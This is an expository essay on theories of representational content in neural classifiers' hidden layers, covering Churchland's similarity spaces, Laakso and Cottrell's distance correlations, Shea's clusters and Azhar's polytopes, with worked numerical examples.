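# What the internal states of neural classifiers represent: similarity structure and stable activation

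## Hidden layers, and two ways their states could have content

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given the pixels of a photograph, it might return the label "cat" rather than "dog" or "truck". Between the pixels and the label are one or more hidden layers, whose patterns of activity result from training and are not specified in advance. Engineers routinely call these patterns representations, which raises a question that philosophers of mind have long asked about brains, namely what, if anything, a given pattern is about, and what makes it about that thing rather than something else. According to one family of answers, this depends on the similarities between the pattern and the network's other patterns, while according to another it depends on whatever reliably causes the pattern.

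### How a classifier computes

A feedforward classifier passes numbers in one direction through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. In the input layer the activations encode the thing to classify; for a greyscale photograph, each unit might hold the brightness of one pixel. A unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the total through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

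activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit receives pixel values of 0.5 and 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. The total is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1, so the activation is 0.3. If the first pixel darkens to 0.2, the total falls to −0.3 and the unit outputs zero. This cutoff at zero makes the activation function nonlinear. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) points out that without nonlinear activation functions, a single linear layer could replace the whole stack of layers.

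The last hidden layer feeds an output layer with one unit per class, and the totals in those units serve as class scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

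Training sets the weights and biases, which typically start out random. The network runs on examples whose correct labels people have supplied, and a loss function measures its error on each one. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.4 and a probability of 0.09 gives a loss of about 2.4. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates, layer by layer from the output backwards, how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the network labels most of its examples correctly.

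A designer decides that an input unit encodes the brightness of a pixel and that a certain output unit encodes "truck". As Townsend explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), no designer chooses the code for the hidden layer, and two networks with different random starting weights can perform equally well yet end up with very different final weights. Anyone who wants to know what a hidden pattern stands for therefore has to investigate, and needs an account of what would make an answer correct.

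### A network with two hidden units

Real hidden layers often have hundreds or thousands of units. A layer with two ReLU units is small enough to draw on graph paper. For each photograph it produces a pair of numbers, its activation vector, and that pair is also a point in the layer's activation space, the set of all pairs the layer could produce. The average of the activation vectors for all the cat photographs is the cat centroid. Suppose that training on cats, dogs and trucks leaves the three centroids here:

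| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Distance to cat | Distance to dog | Distance to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | – | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | – | 0.61 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.61 | – |

The distances are straight-line distances. For instance, cat and dog differ by 0.2 on each unit, so the distance between them is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28.

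Unit 1 is high for cats and dogs and low for trucks, so it looks a bit like an animal detector. Unit 2's value for trucks falls between its values for cats and dogs, and it is hard to describe what it responds to with an ordinary word. The distances look more orderly, with the two animals close together and the truck far from both.

### Vehicles and contents, types and particulars

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the thing that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the small network, candidate vehicles include the activation of unit 1, the whole pair (0.9, 0.2), the cluster of points around the cat centroid, and the distance of 0.28 between cat and dog. Candidate contents include cats, fur and pointed ears. Researchers who study network internals often use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples in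 which features are parts of a network, joined by weights, and others in which they are things in a picture, such as a dog's snout. This distinction separates two research questions, what a network represents and which part of it does the representing, and a researcher can get one right and the other wrong.

Knowing which internal state is the vehicle of a representation may not settle what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. This question is also a practical one for classifiers. If every cat in the training photographs is furry and has pointed ears, the training labels alone cannot separate "cat" from "furry thing with pointed ears".

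Contents also differ in whether they are general. A type is a kind that many things can belong to, and a particular is one individual thing. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, gives the example of three orange tabby cats, which are three particulars of one type. The label "cat" names a type. An individual cat is a particular, and so is a photograph of it, but they are different sorts of particular, and one cat can appear in many photographs.

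An activation vector is a particular event that happens when the network runs on one photograph, but that doesn't mean the vector is about that photograph. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, who introduced the distinction between types and their instances, used the word "the" as an example. It might occur twenty times on a printed page, and each inscription is a particular thing, yet for Peirce each is a sign of the same type.

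### Why content needs room for error

In machine learning, "representation" often means only an intermediate activation, as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In that sense every hidden pattern is a representation, which leaves little to dispute. Philosophers require more, usually that a representation could be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days without sun. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the thing in front of the system.

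Suppose the small network runs on a photograph of a small fox. The hidden layer produces (0.85, 0.25), a point only 0.07 from the cat centroid, and the output is "cat". We would naturally say that the hidden state means *cat* and is mistaken. The simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it, rules out this mistake. Because the fox caused the state, the state's content must include foxes, so it means *cat or small fox*, which is true of the fox. The theory would rule out any other apparent mistake in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it is the main reason that correlation alone looks too weak to fix content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the problem with a horse that triggers the "dog" state in poor lighting.

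Measuring the correlation more carefully doesn't help. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, yet the wearer's visual states carry just as much information about the object's location as anyone else's. Finding an error requires something besides information, such as a task. As an example, Baker and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that the brain's fusiform face area, which responds to faces, responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. Considered only as a carrier of information, the area represents *face or outlet* and is always right, but if its task is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

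Harding gives a version of this for artificial networks. Roughly, an activation vector misrepresents an input when the later layers, processing the vector as they usually do, treat the input as having a property it lacks. The fox's vector misrepresents its input because the output layer classifies the fox as a cat. The training task sets the standard of correctness, which is convenient because a classifier's task is much easier to state than a brain's.

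A wrong label is poor evidence that a hidden state misrepresents the input. Baker and colleagues also describe misuse, in which a state carries the right information but later processing mishandles it. The small network has no "fox" output, so it would mislabel the fox whatever happened in the hidden layer.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a state represents anything at all. But a theory that assigns the content *cat* to a state still has to explain why that content excludes foxes, even though foxes can produce the state.

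### The two proposals

On the similarity proposal, the pattern (0.9, 0.2) stands for cats because it lies close to the network's pattern for dog and far from its pattern for truck. The numbers have no significance by themselves. Adding 0.5 to unit 1 for every class would not change the content, on this view, because the distances between patterns would stay the same. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the best-known account of this kind for neural networks. The underlying idea is a relation-preserving map. Cats are more like dogs than like trucks, and the distances inside the network keep that order. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that such correspondences are everywhere, so a theory that required nothing more would count any structure as a representation. Many defenders therefore add that the system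 must be able to exploit the correspondence.

On the stability proposal, the same pattern represents cats because cats reliably produce it. The layer returns to somewhere near (0.9, 0.2) when a cat is photographed from the left, in dimmer light, or half hidden behind a chair. The positions of dog and truck do not affect what the pattern represents. In a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, "stable" can mean that activity settles and persists. A feedforward network computes once per input and stops, so its activity can be stable only in the sense that it recurs. Baker and colleagues describe a state with the content "there is a cat" that occurs whatever the angle of view, and whether someone sees, hears or touches the animal. The proposal is related to indicator theories in philosophy, according to which a state represents a condition by reliably occurring when that condition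 holds.

The fox is a problem for both accounts. If a state's reliable causes determine its content, small foxes may be among those causes. If a state's position determines its content, the fox's vector is in almost the same position as the cat's, and something has to make that position mean *cat* instead of *small furry animal with pointed ears*.

### Relation or response, type or particular

The vehicle of a representation and its content raise separate questions. The vehicle may be a relation among states, or a response that the system could have whatever its other states were. The content may be a type or a particular. Either kind of vehicle is compatible with either kind of content, although similarity seems suited to types, because kinds resemble one another in graded ways, and stability seems suited to keeping track of a particular object as the view changes.

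| | Content is a type | Content is a particular |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle is a relation** | Being near dog and far from truck stands for *cat* | One pattern's distances to the others stand for this cat, or this photograph |
| **Vehicle is a response** | Activity that recurs for any cat stands for *cat* | Activity that recurs for one cat alone stands for that cat |

Relations can be specific enough to pick out particulars. The fox's vector lies 0.07 from the cat centroid, 0.21 from dog and 0.75 from truck. Because the three centroids are not on one line, no other point in the plane has those three distances, so they identify the vector as precisely as its coordinates do. Identifying a vector is still less than referring to a fox. Downes (2009), in *The Network Phenomenon*, discusses an old network, the "Jets and Sharks" model, in which hidden units stand for individual people. On Downes's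 account, a unit stands for its person purely through its connections to other units, not through any property of its own.

Responses can be general or specific. A unit that fires for any vertical edge responds to a type. To explain responses to particulars, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a set of mental pointers. *The Structure of Systematicity in the Brain* (2021) describes how they index up to about four locations in a scene at once. Each pointer picks out a place without describing it, whatever is there. Pylyshyn was modelling vision, though, and an ordinary classifier has no obvious equivalent.

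A classifier can have a class with only one member. Townsend describes a face-recognition network by Cottrell with 256 hidden units, trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures without faces. Some of its output units indicate whether the picture shows a face and whether the face is male or female. Five others encode a binary "name" for each of the eleven people, and the network was right on 98% of new photographs of those people. The same hidden layer is therefore used to label both types and individuals. It is harder to say whether any hidden state is about one of the eleven people or only about faces that look like that person's, since an identical twin would presumably get the same name.

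## Content from position in a space of similarities

Paul Churchland gave two versions of the similarity account. In the first, from 1989, each hidden unit stands for a property, and its activation measures how much of that property the input has. Townsend reproduces one of Churchland's illustrations, a colour space in which each axis codes for a range of wavelengths and a colour is a position along all the axes. In the small network with two hidden units, unit 1 might stand for being an animal. The cat centroid's 0.9 would then mean "very much an animal", and the content of the pair (0.9, 0.2) would combine the contents of the two units' activations. Two activation vectors would have the same content only if they matched on every unit.

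Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, cite three psychological findings in favour of Churchland's account. People largely agree about which things are similar, they identify a word faster just after seeing a related one, and some members of a category seem more typical to them than others. If similar meanings lie close together in a space, that would help explain all three. But none of these findings depends on what the axes of the space stand for, and the axes were the weak part of the account.

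### Cottrell's face network

Churchland illustrated the account with Cottrell's face-recognition network, which learned to name eleven people. Cottrell and a colleague had described it in 1990. Its input layer is a 64 × 64 grid of units, one for the grey level of each pixel. Townsend describes the hidden layer as having 256 units, but the correct number is probably 80, which Townsend uses when building new networks to match Churchland's example. After training, the network labelled every training picture correctly. With strangers and unfamiliar scenes, it always distinguished faces from non-faces and identified the person's sex correctly about 80% of the time.

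The hidden activation vectors for faces occupy one region of the space, and those for non-faces occupy another. The face region divides into male and female parts, and each part divides into smaller regions for individual people. Churchland took the average of each part as its typical face, and vectors midway between the male and female averages correspond to faces of ambiguous sex. The network had output units for "face", "male" and "female", so its hidden layer had to separate those groups for it to learn the task. But no output unit stood for ambiguity, so the graded positions between the regions are better evidence that distance in the space carries information than the separation of the groups is.

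The axes of this space are harder to interpret. Churchland showed the pictures that would most strongly activate individual hidden units, and these correspond to whole faces, not to noses or chins, so an axis doesn't stand for the width of a nose or anything else with an ordinary name. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, was similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it had a characteristic pattern for vowels and another for consonants, each spread across all its hidden units, rather than a single unit for either.

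### The problem of matching two networks

In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that a theory of meaning based on positions in a similarity space assumes the sameness of meaning it is supposed to explain. If your concept of a dog and mine are similar because they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need to know when spaces in two different heads count as the same. They would at least need the same dimensions, which means dimensions with the same meanings. This objection applies even if every axis has a clear meaning.

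Two neural networks that start from different random weights end up with hidden units that respond to different things, and if one has 80 hidden units and the other has 40, their units can't be paired one to one. By Churchland's first account, the two networks could never share a content, no matter how closely they agreed about which pictures showed cats. The same would be true of two people, whose brains differ in their connections at least as much.

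Fodor and Lepore also argued that if a state's content depends on its relations to all the other states, then what someone means by "dog" depends partly on what they mean by "lightbulb". This view is called semantic holism, and Fodor and Lepore thought it would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible, because no two people have all their other thoughts in common. Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations among states determine content, but they argue that contents can still be compared, because two sets of relations can be similar without being identical, and we can measure how similar they are.

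Churchland's second account, from 1998, drops the meanings of the axes. On this account, a state's content depends on where its class centroid lies relative to the other centroids. The small network's three centroids form a triangle with sides of 0.28, 0.61 and 0.81. If another network had the same triangle elsewhere in its activation space, even rotated or reflected, its states would have the same contents on this account. With more classes, the triangle becomes a many-dimensional solid. In Churchland's example, two imaginary networks sort faces into four families, and their centroids form the same shape at different positions and angles.

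### Comparing lists of distances

Laakso and Cottrell turned this idea into a measurement. They give two networks the same inputs and record the hidden activation vector for each input. Within each network, they calculate the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors, which gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances for m inputs. Then they calculate the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the distances rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one list rises exactly as the other falls.

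Imagine a second network with three hidden units and centroids at (1.2, 0.3, 0.5) for cat, (0.9, 0.7, 0.5) for dog and (0.1, 0.2, 1.4) for truck. No unit in it corresponds to a unit in the first network, and there is one unit too many. The distances are still easy to compare:

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Cat and truck | 0.81 | 1.42 |
| Dog and truck | 0.61 | 1.30 |

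The correlation between the two networks' distances is 0.97. If the second network's dog and truck centroids were swapped, it would be −0.86. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either space doesn't change the distances, and stretching a space uniformly changes them all by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same. Churchland had proposed a different formula, which divides the difference between each pair of corresponding distances by their sum, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. That formula gives these two networks only 0.69, mostly because the second network's triangle of centroids is about twice as large. Townsend compared the two measures, found that they can disagree, and preferred the correlation. Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with models.

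### The colour experiments

For their test, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of the light it reflected at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. In the first experiment they kept 12 of the 61 measurements and encoded them in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of four species:

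- The "real" encoding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each of the 12 as an eight-digit binary number, making 96 inputs of 0 or 1.
- The Gaussian encoding spread each of the 12 across five units as a bell-shaped bump.
- The sequential encoding discarded the measurements and gave the network only the sample's position in the list, as three decimal digits. Sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

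The sequential encoding partly reflects similarity in colour, because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. But some neighbours in the list have codes that are far apart, such as samples 459 and 460, whose last digits are 9 and 0.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding. Each network had three hidden units and its own random starting weights. Among networks with the same encoding, every correlation between distance lists was above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8, and those with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

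The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real one, with all 61 measurements. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these average correlations:

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of different sizes (3 to 10 units) | 0.934 | 0.934 |
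| Ten networks with 5 hidden units and different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layer and its own input (3 to 10 units) | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The low figures in the last row show that the hidden layers were not simply copying similarities already present in the input. Laakso and Cottrell published a longer account in 2000, and Townsend later repeated the full set of experiments with similar results.

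The evidence is strong for networks that differ in size or starting weights, but weaker for networks with different "senses", or input encodings. The real and Gaussian inputs already had almost identical similarity structures, with a correlation of nearly 1, so agreement between those two groups of networks is unsurprising. The binary encoding is a better test, since its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6 at the input. The sequential encoding is the hardest test, and in the second experiment the correlation between the real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was most likely because they trained the networks for less time. Even if they are right, the strongest version of the claim, that very different senses lead to the same inner structure, has little support.

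A high correlation may show only that both networks sort their inputs well. Any network that sorts colours well will tend to put two reds close together and a red and a blue further apart. Two such networks will have correlated distance lists even if one puts purple next to red and the other puts it next to green. Townsend's results with faces suggest that this can happen. Townsend trained networks to identify people in two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15, and calculated the correlations first with all the activation vectors and then with only the centroid for each person.

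| Hidden units | Vectors compared | 10 people | 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | All | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 80 | Centroids | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | All | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 25 | Centroids | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks agreed well on the first measure and hardly at all on the second, although they too identified people accurately. This is probably because the first measure mostly reflected the difference between same-person and different-person pairs. Churchland's revised account locates content in the relations among centroids, so it implies that two of these smaller networks have different contents for the same person, even though they attach the same name to the same photographs. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to doubt that distances between centroids fix content. Colours may be a more favourable case for the account than faces, since the five colours have fairly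 definite similarities to one another and ten arbitrary people don't.

### What Fodor and Lepore could still say

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hard or heavy. Laakso and Cottrell had offered a way to judge whether two systems with different numbers of neurons are in similar neural states. Concluding that the states also have similar contents requires a further premise connecting neural similarity with similarity of content, and Fodor and Lepore could find no argument for it. The premise doesn't follow from physicalism, which implies only that identical brain states have identical contents and leaves open what follows when they merely correspond.

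They support this with an example. My concept of a rock has a position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same position on these, but your space also has a dimension for being alive, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but our concepts of a rock look quite different. The example counts against Churchland's suggestion that one could compare two spaces by finding the smaller inside the larger. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses the distances in your whole space. Your extra dimension would alter the distances from rocks to turtles, pebbles and people, so the correlation between our lists of distances would probably fall.

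Another of Fodor and Lepore's arguments is harder to answer. Churchland had come to accept that the dimensions of a semantic space might get their meanings from causal relations to things in the world. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if red things can give a dimension its meaning in that way, dogs couldn't give the concept of a dog its meaning in the same way. The concept's position in the space would then not be needed to explain its meaning.

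Dropping the meanings of the axes avoids the argument in that form, but a similar problem arises for the whole arrangement. A network that classifies sparrows, finches and hammers could have centroids exactly 0.28, 0.61 and 0.81 apart, matching the first network perfectly, yet its states are presumably not about cats, dogs and trucks. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each vector with the input that produced it, then comparing the distance between two reds in one network with the distance between the same two reds in the other. Their result answers the complaint that networks with different units can't be compared, but because the labels record what caused each vector, the comparison relies on the kind of relation that the rival account uses to explain content.

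### Resemblance to the world

Comparing two networks doesn't explain how either is connected to cats. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie propose that the connection is a resemblance. On their theory, as Townsend sets it out, the activation vectors in a layer together represent a domain when the similarities and differences among the vectors systematically reflect those among the things in the domain. A single vector doesn't resemble a cat in any interesting way, but gets its content from its place among the other vectors. The sparrow network and the cat network would then differ in content because they resemble different parts of the world. But if the similarities and differences among sparrows, finches and hammers match those among cats, dogs and trucks, each network resembles both.

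O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, argues that anyone who models the mind with neural networks is committed to a theory of this kind, because a network's processing is so closely tied to its vehicles. In an ordinary computer program, a programmer can store "cat" as 17 and "dog" as 4,002, and the program will run just as well with the codes swapped if its rules change to match. In a network, the later layers multiply and add the numbers in the vector itself, so a small change to the vector usually changes the result only slightly, and nearby states tend to get similar treatment. This does not settle whether a given classifier uses the distances between its states.

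Townsend tested the theory on networks that perform several colour tasks. The arrangement of their hidden vectors was consistent across networks, depended on the task, and matched the structure of human colour judgements. Townsend, whose thesis O'Brien and Opie supervised, takes this as support for their theory. The dependence on the task helps the theory because things are similar only in some respect, and the task can pick out that respect. The face networks are less helpful, because Townsend found that the relations among people in them varied and might not follow any intuitive similarity between faces. In that case there may be no structure in the world for the hidden layer to resemble, and it would be hard to explain on this theory why the network's states are about those people.

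### How exact the resemblance must be

Mathematicians have two standard notions of a structure-preserving map. To apply them to the small network, we need a relation among the kinds of thing and a matching relation among the centroids. Let the first be "x is at least as similar to y as to z" and the second be "x is at least as close to y as to z". Suppose that cats are more like dogs than like trucks, that dogs are more like cats than like trucks, and that trucks, being large, are slightly more like dogs than like cats. Let the map f take each kind to its centroid.

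The map is a **homomorphism** if, whenever the first relation holds among three kinds, the second holds among their centroids. It is an **isomorphism** if, in addition, every centroid belongs to exactly one kind and the second relation never holds without the first. Here f is an isomorphism because the three kinds have three distinct centroids and the distances between the centroids are in the right order.

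If we divide the cats into tabbies and Siamese, and the network puts both at (0.9, 0.2), then four kinds share three points, so f can't be an isomorphism. It is still a homomorphism, because merging the two kinds doesn't reverse any comparison. A classifier is supposed to ignore many differences between cats, so a theory that required isomorphism would exclude networks because they work as intended.

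O'Brien and Opie had argued for the same point on more general grounds before Maley made it with a thermometer in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*. A thermometer whose column moves in steps of one centimetre from 0 to 100 has 101 possible heights. Temperature presumably varies continuously, so many temperatures share a height. Maley's main thesis is that structural representation is the same thing as analog representation, in which some magnitude of the vehicle rises or falls with what it represents. The thermometer does this in one dimension, and a map or a photograph does it in several.

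Mallory used to define representation with partial isomorphism, a one-to-one match between parts of the two structures, but gives up that definition in *Formats of representation in large language models*, part of a 2026 exchange with Maley. Mallory now agrees that homomorphism is the better notion and finds it odd that anyone thought otherwise. The two have slightly different cases in mind, both common in classifiers. Maley is thinking of many things in the world that share one vehicle, as the tabbies and the Siamese do, while Mallory means redundancy, where several vehicles share one content, as when (0.9, 0.2) and (0.88, 0.21) both stand for cats.

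Mallory denies that analog and structural representation are the same. A set of vehicles can have an orderly structure that no computation uses, and Mallory counts the set as a structural representation only if the system computes with the relations among the vehicles.

Homomorphism alone is a very weak requirement. A broken layer that produced (0, 0) for every photograph would satisfy the definition above, since no centroid would be further away than any other. Maley's full definition excludes this case by giving each representation a resolution, the smallest difference that it must register. For example, a thermometer may not need to register a difference of half a degree, but it must register one of fifty. Even with that addition, the definition only covers what kind of representation something is, and Maley deliberately leaves aside what makes it a representation at all.

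### Similarity and truth

Fodor and Lepore think that similarity can't be a basis for content, because similarity comes in degrees and truth, at least on the usual view, does not. If the word "dead" stood for a range of conditions similar to being dead, "Nixon is dead" would be true even if Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed. Weakening truth to rough truth doesn't help, they argue, because dogs are similar to cats and it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. In *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson raises the related objection that theories of the brain that rely on similarity cannot supply conditions under which a state is simply true or simply false.

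If position alone determines content, it is hard to find the mistake in how the network represents the fox. The fox's vector lies almost on the cat centroid, and intuitively the network has mistaken a fox for a cat. But small foxes look rather like cats, somewhat less like dogs and nothing like trucks, so the vector could be an accurate record of what the fox resembles.

The best reply comes from a commenter on Jacobson's post, who points out that similarity can supply conditions of accuracy as long as the representation has a definite target and there is some measure of closeness to it. A toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular type of plane than a hobbyist's kit. How much accuracy is enough depends on the purpose, and there is no sharp point at which a model becomes false.

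The fox's vector can be wrong once we specify a target and a respect in which things are similar. The target is the animal in the photograph. The vector is about where it should be if the space is supposed to reflect how animals look, but it is in the wrong place if the space is supposed to reflect how closely they are related, because foxes belong to the dog family and the point should lie nearer to dog than to cat. So the reply works, but similarity supplies neither the target nor the respect. The animal is the target because its photograph caused the vector, and the training task determines which similarities count.

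The reply also leaves accuracy a matter of degree, although a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, treats a whole cluster of vectors as the vehicle, which gives a sharper standard. The network misrepresents the fox if the network's vector for the fox falls in a cluster that stands for a property the fox lacks.

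## Content carried by clusters and regions

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) argued that the vehicles of content in connectionist systems (a term philosophers often use for neural networks) are clusters, groups of activation vectors that lie close together and some way from the rest. In the small network, the vectors for the cat photographs are scattered around (0.9, 0.2). On Shea's account, they share one content, which doesn't depend on how far away the vectors for dogs and trucks are. An investigator needs the distances to find the clusters, but the distances don't determine what the clusters represent.

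### From vectors to clusters

If every vector had its own content, two networks could almost never share any content, which was the problem with Churchland's first account. Even within one network, the vectors for two photographs of the same cat would mean slightly different things, although the output layer classifies both the same way.

Shea criticizes the habit of treating hidden units like output units, as if each had to stand for some property. Some units clearly don't. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* gives the example of Laakso and Cottrell's binary encoding, in which each input unit holds one digit of an eight-digit number, and a digit means nothing until we read it with the other seven.

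According to Shea, a better vehicle would not depend on the details of particular vectors and weights but would still capture how the network does its task. Different networks trained on the task could share it, and it would help to explain how a network gets new inputs right. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a theory of content for neural networks should identify the vehicles, and they add that it must explain how error is possible.

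Shea compares clusters to the 0s and 1s in an ordinary computer. A chip might treat any voltage below 1.4 volts as 0 and any higher voltage as 1, so we can describe the program without giving exact voltages. Similarly, we could say that a photograph put the hidden layer into its cat cluster and leave out the vector. Shea admits the comparison is imperfect. If later processing depends on where in the cluster a vector lies, we also need a finer description.

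To find the clusters, an investigator trains the network until it labels nearly all the training examples correctly, then fixes the weights, runs the examples through again and records the hidden vectors. The investigator discards the examples the network still mislabels, measures the distance between every remaining pair of vectors, and groups those that are close to one another, relative to the spread of the whole set, and far from the rest. Closeness matters because the next layer tends to respond similarly to nearby vectors.

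Shea's illustration shows two compact groups with a wide gap between them. When Townsend plotted the hidden layers of real colour networks, the vectors were concentrated near the edges and corners of the space, and some neighbouring groups had only a small gap between them. In such a network, it could be unclear whether an unusual input belongs to any cluster.

### What a cluster is about

In Townsend's summary of Shea's rule, a cluster represents the class it is most strongly associated with. Shea's own rule is more flexible. Under it, a cluster represents a property "common to and distinctive of" the training examples whose vectors fall in the cluster, meaning that they all have the property and the examples in other clusters don't. The property must also be relevant to whether the input has the properties that the output units stand for.

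The cat cluster probably represents *cat*. But a hidden cluster need not match any output class. NETtalk, for example, had clusters for vowels and consonants, but its output units stood for individual speech sounds. Shea also cites a network by Jeffrey Elman that learned to predict the next word in a text. Its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the training data did not label words as nouns or verbs.

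The requirement of distinctiveness makes a cluster's content depend slightly on which other clusters the layer has, though not on where they are. The small network's cat cluster can't mean *animal*, because the dogs are animals too. A cat cluster could mean *animal* in a network that only sorted cats from trucks.

Every photograph of a cat is also a photograph of a cat or a small fox, so both *cat* and *cat or small fox* are candidates for what a cluster of cat photographs represents. Shea excludes such disjunctions by allowing only natural properties, roughly those that could figure in scientific laws, and leaves the question of which properties are natural to metaphysics. This restriction doesn't exclude *has pointed ears* if all the cats in the training photographs have pointed ears and none of the dogs do.

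The rule allows for misrepresentation. Only correctly classified training examples determine what a cluster means, so a fox presented after training can't change the meaning of the cat cluster. If the fox's vector falls in that cluster, it misrepresents the fox as a cat. The network could make this mistake and still give the right output by luck.

Shea holds that hidden clusters get their content from the outputs they help to produce, and that the output units stand for cats, dogs and trucks because a designer interprets them that way. Cottrell's face network is an awkward case for this view. According to Townsend, its hidden layer first learned to reconstruct the input pictures without labels, and training connected it to output units for names and sex only afterwards. Its male and female regions therefore didn't come from training on sex. On Shea's view, the regions would gain their content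 when the output layer was added, even though nothing in the hidden layer changed. Shea extends the account to networks that learn without labels, but there the content needs another source.

### Explaining success with new inputs

Shea's main argument for giving clusters any content is that networks often succeed with new inputs. Suppose the small network correctly labels a photograph that was not in its training set. We could calculate the result from the pixels and the weights, but that wouldn't explain why the network keeps getting new photographs right. We can explain more if the photograph's vector falls in the existing cat cluster, because from that point on the network does what it did with the cats in training.

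According to Shea, new cats produce vectors in the old cluster because they share a task-relevant property with the training cats, and the cluster keeps track of that property. In Shea's view, this explanation attributes content to the cluster. The argument applies only to networks that succeed with new inputs by using existing clusters, which needs to be checked in each case.

Shea describes an unpublished case in which a network learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. It failed badly on a new batch because all the original tank pictures were taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. Shea says it had picked up the wrong property. Strictly, though, the rule can't assign the content *morning light* to a cluster, because the time of day has nothing to do with whether a picture contains a tank. The rule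 seems to work best for networks that have learned what their designers wanted.

A sceptic could accept the whole explanation but deny that it involves representation, since clusters and the properties that cause vectors to fall in them may be enough. I think the best reply is the fox example. If we call the hidden state for the fox a misrepresentation, we can explain why that output was wrong as well as why other outputs are right.

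### Regions defined by the output

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposes that polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as polygons and cubes, carry informational content. These polytopes are regions of a hidden layer's activation space that have exact boundaries and lead to particular outputs. Wiles and Ollila (1992) had already described regions of hidden space as classes of equivalent outputs and credited the idea to Elman.

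In the simplest example, as Townsend presents it, two hidden units feed one output unit, which calculates

y = tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activations, which can be negative in this network. The tanh function maps the total, 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3, into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. A positive output indicates one class and a negative output the other, so the boundary is the straight line where the total is zero. The vectors (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.1) give totals of 1.9 and −0.4, so they lie on opposite sides of the boundary. More output units would add boundaries and divide the space into more regions.

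Other researchers use the word differently. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), a polytope is a region in which exactly the same ReLU units are on, and a single class can cover a great many polytopes. *On polytopes* argues that listing them all is intractable in general. Azhar's regions are much easier to list because there may be only one for each class.

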